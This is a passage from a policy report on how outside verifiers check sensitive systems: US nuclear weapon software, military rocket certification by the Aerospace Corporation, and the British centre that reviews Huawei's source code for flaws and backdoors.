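The comparison is only as reliable as the compiler, the tool that turns source code into machine instructions. A tampered compiler could insert a hidden command into a program with clean source code. The NSCCA team therefore gets its tools from the original suppliers rather than from the developer, so that a compiler corrupted on the developer's premises would produce a mismatch. If the supplier had corrupted every copy, both files would contain the same hidden command and the comparison would not detect it. To reduce that risk, the developer must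 buy its compilers without letting the seller learn that they are for a nuclear weapon.

### Guarding against the verifier

The manual does not set a clearance level, a type of background investigation or a citizenship rule for NSCCA analysts, and it does not require a particular kind of secure room. Analysts very probably need clearances anyway, because much of what they read is likely to be classified, and the ordinary rules for classified contracts would then apply.

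Clearances and secure rooms mostly protect against leaks. A dishonest verifier of nuclear software could do worse by altering the code, or by finding a hidden command and not reporting it. A clearance investigation may keep such a person out but does little to stop one who passes it, so the manual adds controls on the work.

The team must keep the source code, finished software, tools and test procedures in a secure configuration management system that records each version and change. The system must be non-repudiable, meaning nobody can forge an entry or later deny having made one. Audits then show whether the team verified the recorded version and used only reviewed tools. The final report names the verifier for each procedure. The team must also have security measures to protect the NSCCA itself from sabotage. The manual leaves the details of these measures to the team's plan, and the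 program office accounts for them at a review at least once a year.

The developer and the verifier may share a laboratory, for instance if only one set of suitable hardware exists, but may not use it at the same time. For an NSCCA, sharing also requires a justification and government-approved oversight.

These controls should work fairly well against an analyst who changes a file, but less well against one who sees a hidden command and doesn't report it, because the records would not show the omission. Having a second analyst repeat the work would help. An individual plan may provide for this, but the manual does not require it.

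### Two-person control

Two-person control, which the Air Force calls the Two-Person Concept, requires at least two authorised people to be present for any task involving a nuclear weapon or certain critical components. It is meant to ensure that a lone individual "cannot perform an incorrect act or unauthorized procedure", according to the regulation quoted in The President and the Bomb's *USAF, Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)*. People may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens lives or the weapon's security, but a war-plan exercise does not count as an emergency.

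The second person has to understand the work. The 2013 U.S. Air Force regulation required each member of the pair to be able to detect an incorrect act. A guard who could not read code, for example, would not be able to tell whether a programmer was altering it improperly.

For missile software, Air Force Global Strike Command sends a qualified two-person team to take part in the NSCCA of program data. After the bit-for-bit comparison, the government puts the software under two-person control until the software is decertified or destroyed. The Air Force also uses two-person control when it carries discs of targeting data to missile units.

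The command's NSCCA procedure does not require a second person to watch while a contractor's analyst reads source code. The comparison probably explains the timing of the stricter control, because it should reveal any earlier tampering with the delivered file. After the comparison, the Air Force treats the file as the approved version, and a change could reach a missile unless a later check caught it.

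Under the Personnel Reliability Program, the Defense Department screens and continually monitors people whose duties give them access to nuclear weapons, such as missile crews and maintenance technicians. Supervisors and medical staff watch for signs that someone has become unreliable, such as heavy drinking or a serious illness, and commanders can take that person off nuclear duty. NSCCA analysts work on code and may never go near a weapon, and the software manual does not put them in the programme.

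The 2013 regulation required both members of a two-person team to be certified under the Personnel Reliability Program. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Nuclear Weapons Surety Program* (2020) replaced that regulation and has its own chapter on two-person control. If the requirement still stands, the two Air Force personnel who join an NSCCA are certified, but the contractor's analysts working with them may not be.

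### Who accepts the result

The manual requires the NSCCA team to send its report directly to the Safety Center. Under Global Strike Command's procedure for missiles, the contractor instead gives the report to the program office, which approves it and forwards it with a certification recommendation. A program office under pressure to deliver might soften or delay a report that the Safety Center had not already seen. The manual reduces this risk for apparent sabotage by requiring the team to send those findings directly to the Safety Center.

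The Safety Center decides whether the design meets the nuclear safety criteria. Global Strike Command then reviews the NSCCA report and the operational test results and decides whether the software is ready for use. It may field software with a known discrepancy only if the discrepancy does not affect nuclear safety and both its own safety office and the Safety Center approve. If the software fails certification, the command decides whether to continue with it. Any plan to correct it must allow for the time and cost of another NSCCA.

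The process does not suit developers who like to release small changes often. The Safety Center certifies a complete release, not individual components, and the manual forbids continuous delivery of nuclear critical software because frequent automatic releases would bypass the independent verifier.

### What outsiders can learn

Neither the manual nor the missile procedure gives a price, a typical duration or a count of faults found. The wider certification process may be slow. NSRI (2020), a research institute at the University of Nebraska, reviewed nuclear certification and said it had found ways to streamline it. Segura quotes the head of the Safety Center's weapons division promising, at the time of the 2025 rewrite, to help program offices field their systems "without slowing you down". Neither statement separates delays caused by NSCCA from delays elsewhere in the process.

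The safety record is also hard to interpret. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), noted that nuclear command and control systems had produced a few false alarms in 50 years but no loss. She credited this mostly to very conservative engineering. Independent analysis may have contributed, but simple designs and the people who judged the alarms to be false may have too.

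More detailed evidence is scarce. In the early 1970s the Air Force sponsored the *Software Validation Study*, which examined how developers specified and tested the Minuteman III missile's software. The study is now online, but the government originally offered copies only to qualified requesters. For current systems, Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* notes that the military publicly confirms that it tests nuclear command and control but keeps the quantitative performance data classified.

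NASA has published one engineer's count of the issues he found, but no comparable figure is available for nuclear weapon software. If an NSCCA team had found planted code, the Air Force would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of reported cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to plant any.

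## The Aerospace Corporation and the checking of national security launches

Each program office picks its own outside verifier for nuclear weapon software, but for more than fifty years the US government has relied on a single nonprofit, the Aerospace Corporation of El Segundo, California, to check military and intelligence satellites and the rockets that launch them. Its engineers mostly serve the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which runs the country's spy satellites, and the military office in Los Angeles that buys space systems. That office was the Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center during most of the events described here and is now part of the Space Force.

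A rocket can't be repaired after launch, and a failed launch usually destroys a satellite that took years to build, so the checking has to happen beforehand. It goes faster if the checkers already know the rocket, which the Air Force learned partly from using temporary teams. In the 1980s, according to Aerospace's magazine, Crosslink, regulations required independent reviews for all boosters and many satellite missions. People from Aerospace, the government and contractors would review one mission, present a risk assessment and disband. The teams were large, had no permanent members and often reported so late that any fix was expensive. In the mid-1990s the Air Force largely dropped the reviews to save money, though the NRO did not. Aerospace has an interest in making permanent staff look necessary, but a team that has to learn each rocket from scratch probably will report late.

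### Access in return for not competing

Aerospace operates a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). An FFRDC is an organisation outside the government that meets a special long-term research or development need for an agency, its sponsor, when the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors could not meet it as effectively. A university, a nonprofit or a separate unit of an industrial company may run one. FFRDCs fall somewhere between the contractors who did most of NASA's software checking and the civil servants who are now replacing them.

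Under section 35.017 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation, a federally funded research and development center has more access to government and supplier data, including proprietary data, than an ordinary contractor has. It can also call on government employees and use government equipment and premises. In return, it must work in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and disclose its affairs fully to its sponsor. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private companies.

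The ban on competing matters most to the companies that hand over the data. A rocket company could reasonably refuse to show its engine test results to a verification firm that might bid against it next year, but it has less to fear from an organisation that cannot bid. A written agreement about the data is still needed, and the Air Force has signed one with each company that wanted a new rocket certified.

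The ban also has exceptions. Under *FAR Overhaul*, the government's rewrite of the rules, it does not cover what the center's parent organisation does outside the center. A center may also work for other customers if its agreement with the sponsor permits this and sets out the procedure. In *Your Industry Partner in Space* (2025), the Aerospace Corporation offers private companies independent verification of space hardware and software, and investors assessments of technical risk. This need not break any rule, but the corporation could be earning fees in the same industry while advising the government on which rockets to trust. Before opening its files, a launch company would want to know how the corporation separates the two kinds of work.

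An agreement between sponsor and center lasts at most five years. Before renewing it, the sponsor must review whether it still needs the center, whether someone else could do the work, and whether the center has remained objective. The head of the sponsoring agency makes the final decision. An agency that sets up a center must have enough expertise of its own to judge the center's work. *Part 35—Research and Development Contracting* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and new wording, shows that the 2025 rewrite moved the policy to section 35.402 and left its terms largely unchanged.

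### Clearances and rooms

The ordinary rules for classified contracts, rather than the FFRDC rule, determine what clearances Aerospace's engineers need. The corporation must have a facility clearance, and each engineer's clearance level depends on what that engineer has to read. An engineer who reviews a rocket's engine may deal mostly with company secrets, but one who checks how a spy satellite will ride on that rocket will probably need a Top Secret clearance, approval for sensitive compartmented information, and a SCIF to work in.

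Launch companies also have to prepare for classified cargo. In a 2011 strategy agreed with the U.S. Air Force and NASA, the NRO reported that it had begun paying new companies to study the security and processing requirements of classified satellites.

### From design data to launch advice

The checking follows a task list called the Launch Verification Matrix. Conley (2024) describes it in *LVM Confidence Factor* as the core of the Space Force's independent verification and validation of rockets. Conley is a chief engineer at Aerospace, which developed the matrix after a government review of launches in 1999. The engineers do about 500 of the tasks once, to validate a rocket's design, and repeat about 200 others for each launch.

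Each task starts with the developer's design and test data. How much further the engineers go depends on a depth-of-effort score:

| Score | What the engineers do |
|---|---|
| 5 | Build a complete model and analysis of their own |
| 4 | Build part of one |
| 3 | Do limited analysis, relying largely on the developer's assumptions |
| 2 | Read the developer's modelling and analysis documents |
| 1 | Read a very small part of those documents |
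| 0 | Nothing, because the Space Force has suspended the task |

Suppose the engineers are checking how far a rocket bends in high winds. At level 5 they would build their own model of the structure and compare its predictions with the developer's. If the developer had modeled the upper stage as too stiff, the predictions should differ. At level 2 they would read the developer's report, where the numbers might be fully consistent with the mistaken assumption.

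Paper checks don't catch a badly made part, so the engineers also look at production and testing. The Aerospace Corporation's published list of these tasks includes assessing whether a developer passes its specifications on to its suppliers, how it handles parts that fail inspection, whether it is ready to begin a test, and how it decides to accept finished hardware. During launches, the engineers watch the rocket's data from their own control center. Software there can alert them when a sensor reading approaches a limit, and the Aerospace Corporation says they can now ask the software questions in ordinary language. The engineers keep the data to judge later rockets.

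At the end of the checks, the corporation gives advice and a military commander decides whether the rocket is fit to fly. The military also has to approve changes to the checks themselves. If an Aerospace engineer wants to change the depth of a task, the chief engineers of the corporation and the Space Force must both approve the change before it goes to a Space Force board for approval.

### Certifying the Falcon 9

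In 2011 the Air Force was buying its large launches from one company, United Launch Alliance (ULA), a joint venture of Boeing and Lockheed Martin. ULA's Atlas V rocket used a Russian engine, and the Air Force wanted other suppliers. That October it published a guide to certifying new rockets.

The guide lets a company substitute flight experience for some disclosure. These missions require a launch vehicle in the low-risk category, whose design must be at least 98 percent reliable. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Air Force's Certification of Space Launch Vehicles* (2020) describes four routes to that category. One relies mainly on 14 consecutive successful flights in the same configuration. Another requires as few as two, but the company must give the Air Force extensive data on its processes, designs and tests. A company with a long record can therefore probably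 keep more of its engineering private.

SpaceX had a new rocket and wanted military business quickly. In June 2013 it signed a cooperative research and development agreement with the Air Force, which lets the government see a company's data while protecting both parties' intellectual property. GAO's *Launch Services New Entrant Certification Guide*, a 2013 report by Congress's auditors, notes that the Air Force required such an agreement for certification.

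SpaceX then flew three certification missions between September 2013 and January 2014. Its president, Shotwell (2015), told Congress in *Statement of Gwynne Shotwell* that commercial customers had paid for all three and that the Air Force accepted them in July 2014. Five earlier flights did not count because they used an older version of the rocket.

Besides the flights, which were the smaller part of the work, SpaceX had to satisfy the Air Force about the rocket's design and how the company engineered, built and assembled it. The U.S. Air Force reported in *Air Force's Space and Missile Systems Center Certifies SpaceX for National Security* that the effort covered 125 criteria and more than 2,800 tasks. The examiners verified 160 requirements for the connection between rocket and satellite, reviewed 21 major subsystems and carried out 700 audits. The effort took two years, 150 people and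 more than $60 million of the Air Force's money. The Air Force did not say how many of the 150 worked for Aerospace. Aerospace said in December 2018 that it had worked with SpaceX for six years, which suggests that it started some months before the agreement.

### Quarrels over the rules

New companies had complained about the rules before SpaceX signed. SpaceNews reported in 2013 that they thought ULA had two advantages: about $1 billion a year in Air Force payments not tied to particular missions, and design specifications that might describe ULA's existing rockets. Shotwell added that the Air Force had bought 28 launches on the Atlas V and Delta IV in 1998, four years before either flew. SpaceX sued the Air Force, then agreed in January 2015 to drop the suit, according to Arkansas Online.

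By then the certification was late. The Air Force had expected to finish it in December 2014, according to Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. Air Force certifies SpaceX for national security launches*. When it missed that date, Air Force Secretary Deborah James ordered an independent review led by Larry Welch, a retired general and former head of the service.

*U.S. Air Force overstepped bounds in SpaceX certification* (Shalal, 2015) reported that Welch faulted both the Air Force and SpaceX. He concluded that the Air Force had treated certification as a detailed design review. It had dictated changes to the rocket and even to the company's organisation, and had built up more than 400 issues to resolve. Welch thought certification should only establish that SpaceX could meet the overall requirements, since the Air Force would examine each launch closely anyway. SpaceX had assumed that its record of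 successful flights would be enough and had not expected to resolve any issues. Welch called the result "the worst of all worlds" because the government was eliminating the benefits it had hoped to get from a commercial supplier.

Aerospace supplied much of the technical expertise for this process, so its engineers may well have raised some of the 400 issues. Shalal's account of the review blames only the Air Force and SpaceX.

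*SpaceX's Falcon 9 Rocket Certified for Military Launches*, an article on Space.com, cites industry sources who said that SpaceX's habit of adjusting the rocket between launches had also added to the delay. Verifiers' findings apply to the version they examined, so when the developer changes the rocket, someone has to work out which findings still hold. The Air Force's nuclear software manual avoids this problem by forbidding continuous releases, but SpaceX was improving its rocket for commercial customers.

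James accepted Welch's findings. The Air Force said in *AF releases results of Space Launch Process review* (2015) that it and SpaceX would revise their agreement at once. The remaining work mostly concerned the second-stage engine, the fairing (the nose cone that shields the satellite) and contamination control. The Air Force certified the Falcon 9 in May 2015 and moved the certification to an upgraded version of the rocket the following January. That version still needed joint work before it could carry a national security satellite, according to the U.S. Space Force's *SpaceX Falcon 9 Upgrade certified for National Security Space launches*.

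Welch's panel finished a broader report that summer. Via Satellite's *IDA Finishes Review of Air Force's Launch Vehicle Certification Procedure* (2015) lists the four phases the panel recommended: deciding whether a provider is eligible, qualifying its launch system, certifying the system, and checking that each flight is ready. The panel also thought that requiring a company to finish certification before competing for a launch was unnecessarily restrictive. The Air Force now lets a company bid if the certifying official expects it to finish in time.

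That change brings in competitors sooner, but it can leave verifiers short of time, because any data delivered late after the government has awarded a launch cuts into their own analysis. The Inspector General raised this concern in a heavily redacted 2020 report. It found that the Air Force had generally followed its own guide with SpaceX and three other companies, but warned that too little time for independent verification could leave officials unable to judge a rocket's reliability. A draft had recommended a plan for companies that miss agreed dates for delivering technical data. The Inspector General dropped that recommendation after the Air Force produced documents it had not supplied earlier.

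In December 2018 a Falcon 9 launched a GPS satellite for the Air Force. The Aerospace Corporation (2018) said it had performed a complete independent verification of both the rocket and the satellite.

### New rockets since 2024

ULA submitted its Vulcan rocket for certification in February 2015. The Space Force certified it in March 2025, after two flights in 2024. Between the second flight and the certification, Conley wrote that Vulcan would fly several missions with every check at its normal depth before anyone considered reducing the checks.

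Blue Origin's New Glenn was still going through certification when it made its second flight in November 2025. Oxford (2025), in *Space Systems Command advances New Glenn certification after latest launch*, reported that a Space Force certification team observed the flight and that the NRO was helping to manage the process.

### What a permanent workforce buys

A verification firm that wins a single classified contract may have to wait for clearances because it cannot keep cleared people in reserve. Aerospace always has classified work, so its engineers can stay eligible from one launch to the next. For a new satellite, they mostly need a new need-to-know decision and any special approvals. This should save months, though no figure seems to be public. The reported reasons for the Falcon 9 delay do not include clearances, which is consistent with the workforce already being cleared, but also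 with most of the disputed material being SpaceX's own and not classified.

The evidence that a permanent organization preserves knowledge is better. The 1980s teams disbanded after each mission, whereas Aerospace had worked with SpaceX for about six years by the 2018 GPS launch.

Career moves are harder to assess. Section 35.017 restricts the center but has no rule for an engineer who reads SpaceX's engine data and then takes a job at Blue Origin. By contrast, the Air Force's nuclear software manual requires a developer to wait three years before hiring a former verifier onto the same program. Confidentiality agreements and trade-secret law would still apply to the Aerospace engineer. A single long-term employer can also keep a record of what each person has read and remind departing employees of their duties, which is difficult when a dozen firms come and go. This is a sensible argument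 for the model, but the Falcon 9 reviews did not test it.

### What it costs

The Air Force spent $60 million on the certification and gained a second supplier. Shotwell put the price of a Falcon 9 mission at under $100 million, against an average of $376 million for the existing program. By those figures, the saving on one launch would have covered the certification more than four times over. Her comparison may overstate the saving, because she was selling the rockets and the average includes ULA's heaviest launches, which the Falcon 9 could not have carried. Even if the true saving was a quarter of what she claimed, the certification would have paid for itself in about one launch.

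The recurring checks are a more persistent expense, and the Space Force has been cutting them back. Conley reports that engineers reassessed 177 recurring Falcon tasks, scoring each on factors such as design margins, test results and flight history. They reduced the depth of 115 tasks and suspended four. Conley says the cuts helped the program support a fast-growing launch schedule "with constrained resources".

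This may be good management, since a rocket that has flown hundreds of times needs less scrutiny than a new one. It may also mean that the verifier has become too close to a customer in a hurry. Aerospace is independent of SpaceX in every sense that NASA's definition requires, but it depends on money from the government, which wants its satellites in orbit. The FFRDC rule requires the center to be both objective and familiar with its sponsor's needs. These aims can conflict, and the sponsor judges whether the center has met both.

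Conley's slides contain the corporation's fullest reply to such worries. He argues that the lighter checks give the same confidence in a launch, but concedes that engineers who no longer look deeply may miss a new problem that affects the whole rocket and may lose the skills to solve the hardest problems. To guard against both dangers, Aerospace now does the reduced tasks in more depth at a minimum frequency. Particular features of a mission can also trigger a deeper check. This seems to address the loss of skill well, but it does less about closeness to the customer, because the Space Force still approves the depth of each task.

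The Aerospace Corporation answers the complaint that government checking smothers new companies by presenting itself as a go-between. It says it is "helping to bridge both cultures", and its chief executive said in 2018 that it had pioneered the process by which later entrants could compete. But it took Welch's panel, which was outside the certification team, to get the Air Force to change its approach to the Falcon 9. The panel was itself close to the system it was judging, because the Institute for Defense Analyses, which assembled it, is another nonprofit that runs federally funded centers for the Defense Department.

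## Vetted British engineers reading Huawei's source code

The government pays the verifiers in the American cases, but the Chinese telecoms company Huawei pays its own verifiers in Britain. Since 2010 it has employed British engineers in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to search its source code for weaknesses that could threaten Britain's phone and internet networks. The code is a commercial secret rather than a state one, but the British government puts the engineers through Developed Vetting, the same check it requires of its intelligence officers. A US company with valuable but unclassified software could not get its verifiers cleared in this way.

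### How the centre began

BT, which runs much of Britain's telecoms network, signed a contract with Huawei in 2005 as part of a £10 billion upgrade. BT had told officials of Huawei's interest in 2003, but they did not inform ministers until 2006. *Foreign involvement in the Critical National Infrastructure* (2013), a report by Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, found no justification for the delay. British intelligence had warned that China might be able to use flaws in Huawei's equipment to intercept or disrupt traffic, and that such an attack would be very hard to detect.

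At first BT managed the risk itself, with help from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. When other operators began to buy from Huawei, the government wanted to extend similar protection to them, according to the UK Government's *Government Response to the Intelligence and Security Committee's Report of Session 2013-14* (2013). The government suggested an evaluation centre, which Huawei opened in November 2010. Agreeing made good commercial sense for Huawei, because its British record could help it persuade other governments to trust it.

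The centre started slowly. To assess a product, the engineers needed both its code and the code of the platform it ran on, but Huawei did not release both until March 2012, 16 months after the centre opened. The government encouraged operators to use the centre but did not require them to, and in 2013 only three of the five operators with Huawei equipment used it.

GCHQ told the Intelligence and Security Committee that telecoms equipment contained more than a million lines of code, too many for anyone to be sure of catching every flaw. Operators were therefore supposed to design their networks so that Huawei's equipment would be hard for an attacker to exploit and easy for the operator to monitor.

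### Who controlled the work

Most public information about the arrangement comes from a government-led board that has overseen the centre since 2014. Its first report was *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board 1st Annual Report 2015* (2015). The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of GCHQ, later took over GCHQ's role. The board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) describes the arrangement after that change.

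| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Employment and funding | Huawei's British subsidiary owned the centre, paid for it and employed the staff |
| Clearances | GCHQ, and later the NCSC, sponsored them |
| Senior posts | GCHQ led the selection, and Huawei had to agree to the candidate |
| Yearly programme of evaluations | The operators, the NCSC and the centre set priorities together, and an NCSC technical director approved the result |
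| Source code | Huawei's headquarters sent it to the centre |
| Findings | They went to the operators, the NCSC and Huawei's own developers |

The centre's first director, Andy Hopkins, had spent 40 years at GCHQ. To replace him, two GCHQ officials and Huawei's global head of cyber security interviewed three candidates in GCHQ's London office. They chose David Pollington of Microsoft, who already had Developed Vetting clearance from earlier work with the government. He then travelled to Huawei's headquarters in Shenzhen, where the company ratified the appointment. The government thought the process had taken too long.

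Clearance typically took six months, but new engineers could start before it came through. Until then, they could enter the building only when cleared colleagues were present. They did not contribute directly to evaluation reports, and senior cleared staff reviewed all their work. Each recruit also had to sign the Official Secrets Act within a few weeks. Auditors found four uncleared people working there in November 2014, and the board accepted that a government backlog had caused the delay. It thought supervising them was better than leaving the centre short of staff.

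The centre moved to a larger building in Banbury in 2018. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), British government security teams judged the building sufficiently secure, and Huawei's headquarters accredited it to hold all the company's source code. An American SCIF needs only the government's approval. It is reasonable that Huawei also had a say, since the building would hold its most valuable property.

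The board's terms of reference forbid anyone who receives information through the board's work from copying or disclosing it without the owner's written consent, with exceptions such as a court order. They do not list what could leave the building. The board withheld two annexes as commercially sensitive: one on how headquarters delivers information to the centre, and Huawei's letter authorising the centre to operate independently. Either might contain stricter rules about the code.

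The engineers sent many of their findings straight to Huawei. The company tracked potential flaws in its corporate defect system, and in 2014 the engineers sent its developers in China more than 100 reports on security practices. The US Air Force's nuclear verifiers, by contrast, hide from the developer how they found a fault. But Britain wanted Huawei's engineering to improve, and the board made helping the company's developers one of the centre's four objectives. The drawback is that an engineer who helps repair a product may later have to evaluate her own advice.

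The centre also could not stop an operator from using a product. The HCSEC Oversight Board described one operator that installed a Huawei text-messaging system even though an evaluation had found problems. The operator had been expected to upgrade to a version the centre could evaluate, but had not done so by the 2018 report.

### Finding people with both the skill and the clearance

The centre needed British nationals who could find flaws in telecoms software and were able and willing to go through Developed Vetting. Operators who used the centre added that staff also had to be willing to work in Banbury.

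| Year | Staff | Evaluations completed | Recruitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 21 | Not given | |
| 2014 | 25 | 9 | Nine people joined and five left; four posts were vacant |
| 2017 | Not given | 30 | One post was vacant; three recruits failed vetting |
| 2018 | 38 | 42 | One recruit failed vetting |

The 2018 staff figure includes people who had accepted an offer but might not have started. Most of the later evaluations tested a single product or product set in isolation, while a few tested products as part of an operator's network.

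Some recruits resigned when they saw the vetting questionnaire. In the year covered by the 2015 report, two people on probation left because they had not cooperated properly with the process, and the centre dismissed one of them. In both 2017 and 2018, the centre turned away a "significant number" of potential recruits because of the clearance requirement. The board did not say how many, so it is hard to tell how much of the shortage came from vetting rather than from a national lack of cyber security skills. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre* (2013), a review by UK National Security Adviser Kim Darroch, found too few qualified people to fill the posts at the centre, GCHQ and the relevant government departments, which were presumably competing for some of the same candidates.

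The centre tried several remedies. It hired five recruitment agencies, ran stands at exhibitions and sponsored a master's student at Warwick University. Recommendations from existing staff brought in three people in 2014, a third of that year's recruits. The centre also planned to divide the work so that ordinary software testers could run automated tools while specialists did the harder analysis. This widened the pool of people with suitable skills, but it probably did little about the clearance problem because all staff had to be vetted.

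By 2018 the centre had nearly twice as many staff as in 2013 and was meeting the NCSC's target of evaluating each relevant product every two years on average. The requirement therefore did not stop it from growing, though the board still described the pool of available talent as small.

### The oversight board and the auditors

The Intelligence and Security Committee at first assumed that GCHQ ran the centre and Huawei only paid for it. When it learned that the engineers worked for Huawei, it called the arrangement "self-policing" and recommended that GCHQ employ them instead.

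GCHQ defended the existing arrangement. As Huawei employees, the engineers could use internal systems that the company almost never opened to outsiders, including its database of vulnerabilities, and could press colleagues to fix problems. GCHQ said that independent contractors, such as the Canadian firm EWA, had too little influence over the company. The committee replied that GCHQ had compared the arrangement only with using outside contractors, not with using GCHQ itself, which would not be a commercial rival. It also pointed out that better engineering would not protect Britain from a flaw that Huawei had planted deliberately.

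Darroch sided with GCHQ in December 2013. He agreed that having Huawei employ the engineers appeared to create a conflict of interest, but thought it the best way to keep complete access to the code and the people who wrote it. Huawei's nondisclosure agreements with hundreds of suppliers would have complicated access for anyone outside the company. NASA's contractors face a similar problem when they need a separate agreement with each firm whose code they read. Darroch also worried that taxpayers might become liable if GCHQ placed itself between Huawei and its customers.

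He did recommend closer supervision, and the oversight board started work in early 2014. Ciaran Martin of GCHQ chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive, Ryan Ding, as his deputy. The board had 11 members in its first year, including the head of the centre, Huawei's British executive director and Ding. The others came from government, BT and Vodafone. It aimed for consensus, but GCHQ could make the final decision if members disagreed.

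Each year the board commissioned an audit of the centre's independence from Huawei headquarters. The terms of reference required the government to pay for it and the auditors to hold clearances. They also required the chair and deputy chair to agree on the auditor, which gave Huawei a say in who would investigate its influence. The board appointed the accounting firm Ernst & Young.

The auditors looked at budgets, staffing, purchasing, planning of evaluations, reporting, and cooperation from the rest of Huawei. In the audits described here, whose results were published from 2015 to 2020, they found some minor problems but no major concerns. The first audit found that Huawei's senior managers in Britain had been calculating the engineers' bonuses, and that the centre's own managers learned the amounts only afterwards. GCHQ had told the parliamentary committee in 2013 that the technical staff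 did not depend on any Chinese national for their bonuses. Both statements could be true, but Huawei was still deciding part of its verifiers' pay. The centre's managers agreed to review the bonuses in future.

A later audit found that Huawei had taken longer than the agreed 12 weeks to answer four requests for hardware. The centre said its schedule allowed for late deliveries. The HCSEC Oversight Board reported another low-rated problem with delivery times in 2019. The auditors did not accuse Huawei of delaying evaluations on purpose.

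The audits had a narrow scope. The board agreed that the auditors would not judge the engineers' technical competence, which GCHQ reviewed separately, or the security of the building and its computers. They also would not assess whether the overall governance model was appropriate. The committee objected mainly to that model, so a clean audit shows that Huawei mostly followed the agreed rules but does not resolve that objection.

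### Was it the right code?

Reviewing source code is only useful if the code matches what is running in the network. Engineers call this match binary equivalence, because the compiled program that operators install is known as a binary. They test for it by compiling the reviewed code themselves and comparing the result with the binary that operators install, which is essentially the method the Air Force's nuclear verifiers use.

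Huawei's headquarters had been sending the engineers at Banbury only a subset of the source code from its repositories. Huawei's developers also could not get a consistent binary when they built a product repeatedly from the same source. Differences between builds can be harmless, such as a date inserted by the compiler, but if every build is different, an engineer has no simple way to distinguish a harmless change from added code.

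Huawei sent all the code again by December 2017, and the engineers noticed that every new package contained more code than the old one. Fixing the build problem took longer. Huawei examined four products from different parts of its range and found the same underlying faults in each. After what the HCSEC Oversight Board called significant effort on all sides, one of the four could be built repeatably, but no British operator had yet installed that version. The board expected the work on all products to continue until mid-2020.

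Any flaw the engineers found in the code they had was real, and Huawei could fix it. But if they found none, they still could not be confident that the installed software was clean, because it might have come from different code. A dishonest developer could have sent Banbury a harmless version and sold operators another.

The problem also makes the board's earlier conclusions look too confident. In its 2015 report and again in the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2016 Annual Report* (2016), the board was satisfied that the centre had met its obligation to provide assurance that the risks to national security were sufficiently mitigated. By the second report, the centre had been open for more than five years, apparently without a reliable way to match the code it reviewed to the binaries in the network.

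### Limited assurance

In 2018 the board said it could give "only limited assurance" that Britain had sufficiently mitigated the risks from Huawei's equipment. One reason was binary equivalence, and the other was Huawei's use of software from outside suppliers, some of it critical to security. Support for some of this software was due to end in 2020, but Huawei often planned to support the products containing it for longer. This could leave operators with known flaws that the supplier no longer fixed. During a visit to Shenzhen in September 2017, British officials discovered that Huawei was not controlling such components properly.

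The board did not blame the centre for these problems. The NCSC considered the centre's engineers world-class and still thought the centre was the best way to manage the risk. But the NCSC's approach assumed that Huawei followed good industry practice, and the engineers kept finding that it did not.

The board's next report was harsher, finding that by March 2019 Huawei had made no material progress on the previous year's problems and that its proposed solutions were inadequate. The board warned that future products would be difficult to manage safely until Huawei corrected the underlying faults in how it wrote software. The law firm Skadden's *UK Government Issues Report on Huawei* (2019) quotes the board's description of "serious and systematic defects" in Huawei's software engineering and security competence, and adds that the board did not believe Chinese state interference had caused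 them. This was only partly reassuring, because attackers can exploit accidental defects too.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2020*, dated September 2020, came out late. It discussed a flaw of "national significance" in equipment already in use, according to the trade publication Converge Digest. The board had still seen nothing to give it confidence that Huawei could complete its improvement plan. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* notes that the centre's capability had improved in 2019 while the board's assurance remained limited. Huawei still had to fix the problems that the centre's engineers found.

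The last published report, *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*, was more mixed. The board saw "considerable progress" in some areas but no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software engineering and security, according to Total Telecom's *The good, the bad and the unclear*.

### Did Huawei's money compromise the centre?

The centre does not meet NASA's definition of independence. Huawei paid the engineers and agreed their yearly budget with the centre, so they lacked financial independence. They had more managerial independence, because the NCSC approved the list of products to evaluate and GCHQ led senior appointments.

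The published findings are probably better evidence of the engineers' independence than the audits are. People on Huawei's payroll documented failures that embarrassed the company in front of customers and foreign governments, and Huawei kept paying for the work. The centre's 2018 budget was 60 percent larger than the previous year's, although part of the increase covered the move to the new building.

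Huawei (2019) used the reports to advertise its openness, but it overstated the 2019 report's findings when it said the report showed its equipment had no backdoors, which are hidden means of access. The board had said only that it did not believe the defects the engineers found were due to state interference. It could not have ruled out backdoors while it lacked a dependable link between the reviewed code and the code in use.

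The findings are also weak evidence that the engineers were honest, because a dishonest engineer could report hundreds of ordinary mistakes and leave out one deliberate backdoor. Developed Vetting and review by colleagues reduced that risk, and GCHQ did its own technical work to validate the centre's findings. These protections depended on the government and would have worked less well if Huawei alone had chosen and supervised the engineers.

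If GCHQ had employed the engineers, as the committee preferred, there would have been no conflict of interest over their pay. But the engineers might have had less access to Huawei's internal systems, and the build problem would have remained because it began with Huawei's developers. On this evidence, Huawei's funding seems to have done less harm than its failure to supply complete code and repeatable builds, in large part because the government controlled clearances, senior posts and reporting. The case therefore gives little support to a centre that a developer both funds and oversees.

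### After the 5G decision

Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, but the centre stayed open. Huawei equipment was also in Britain's fixed-line and older mobile networks, and presumably still needed checking.

Total Telecom's *Concerns raised over government transparency relating to Huawei*, which relays an article in the *Telegraph*, says that the government has not published an annual report since 2021. Nadine Dorries, then culture secretary, decided that year to keep the report private, and the department now responsible did not comment on her decision. The Total Telecom article says that work continues at Banbury, but that it is unclear whether the board still produces the report.

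## Private cybersecurity assessors for US defence contractors

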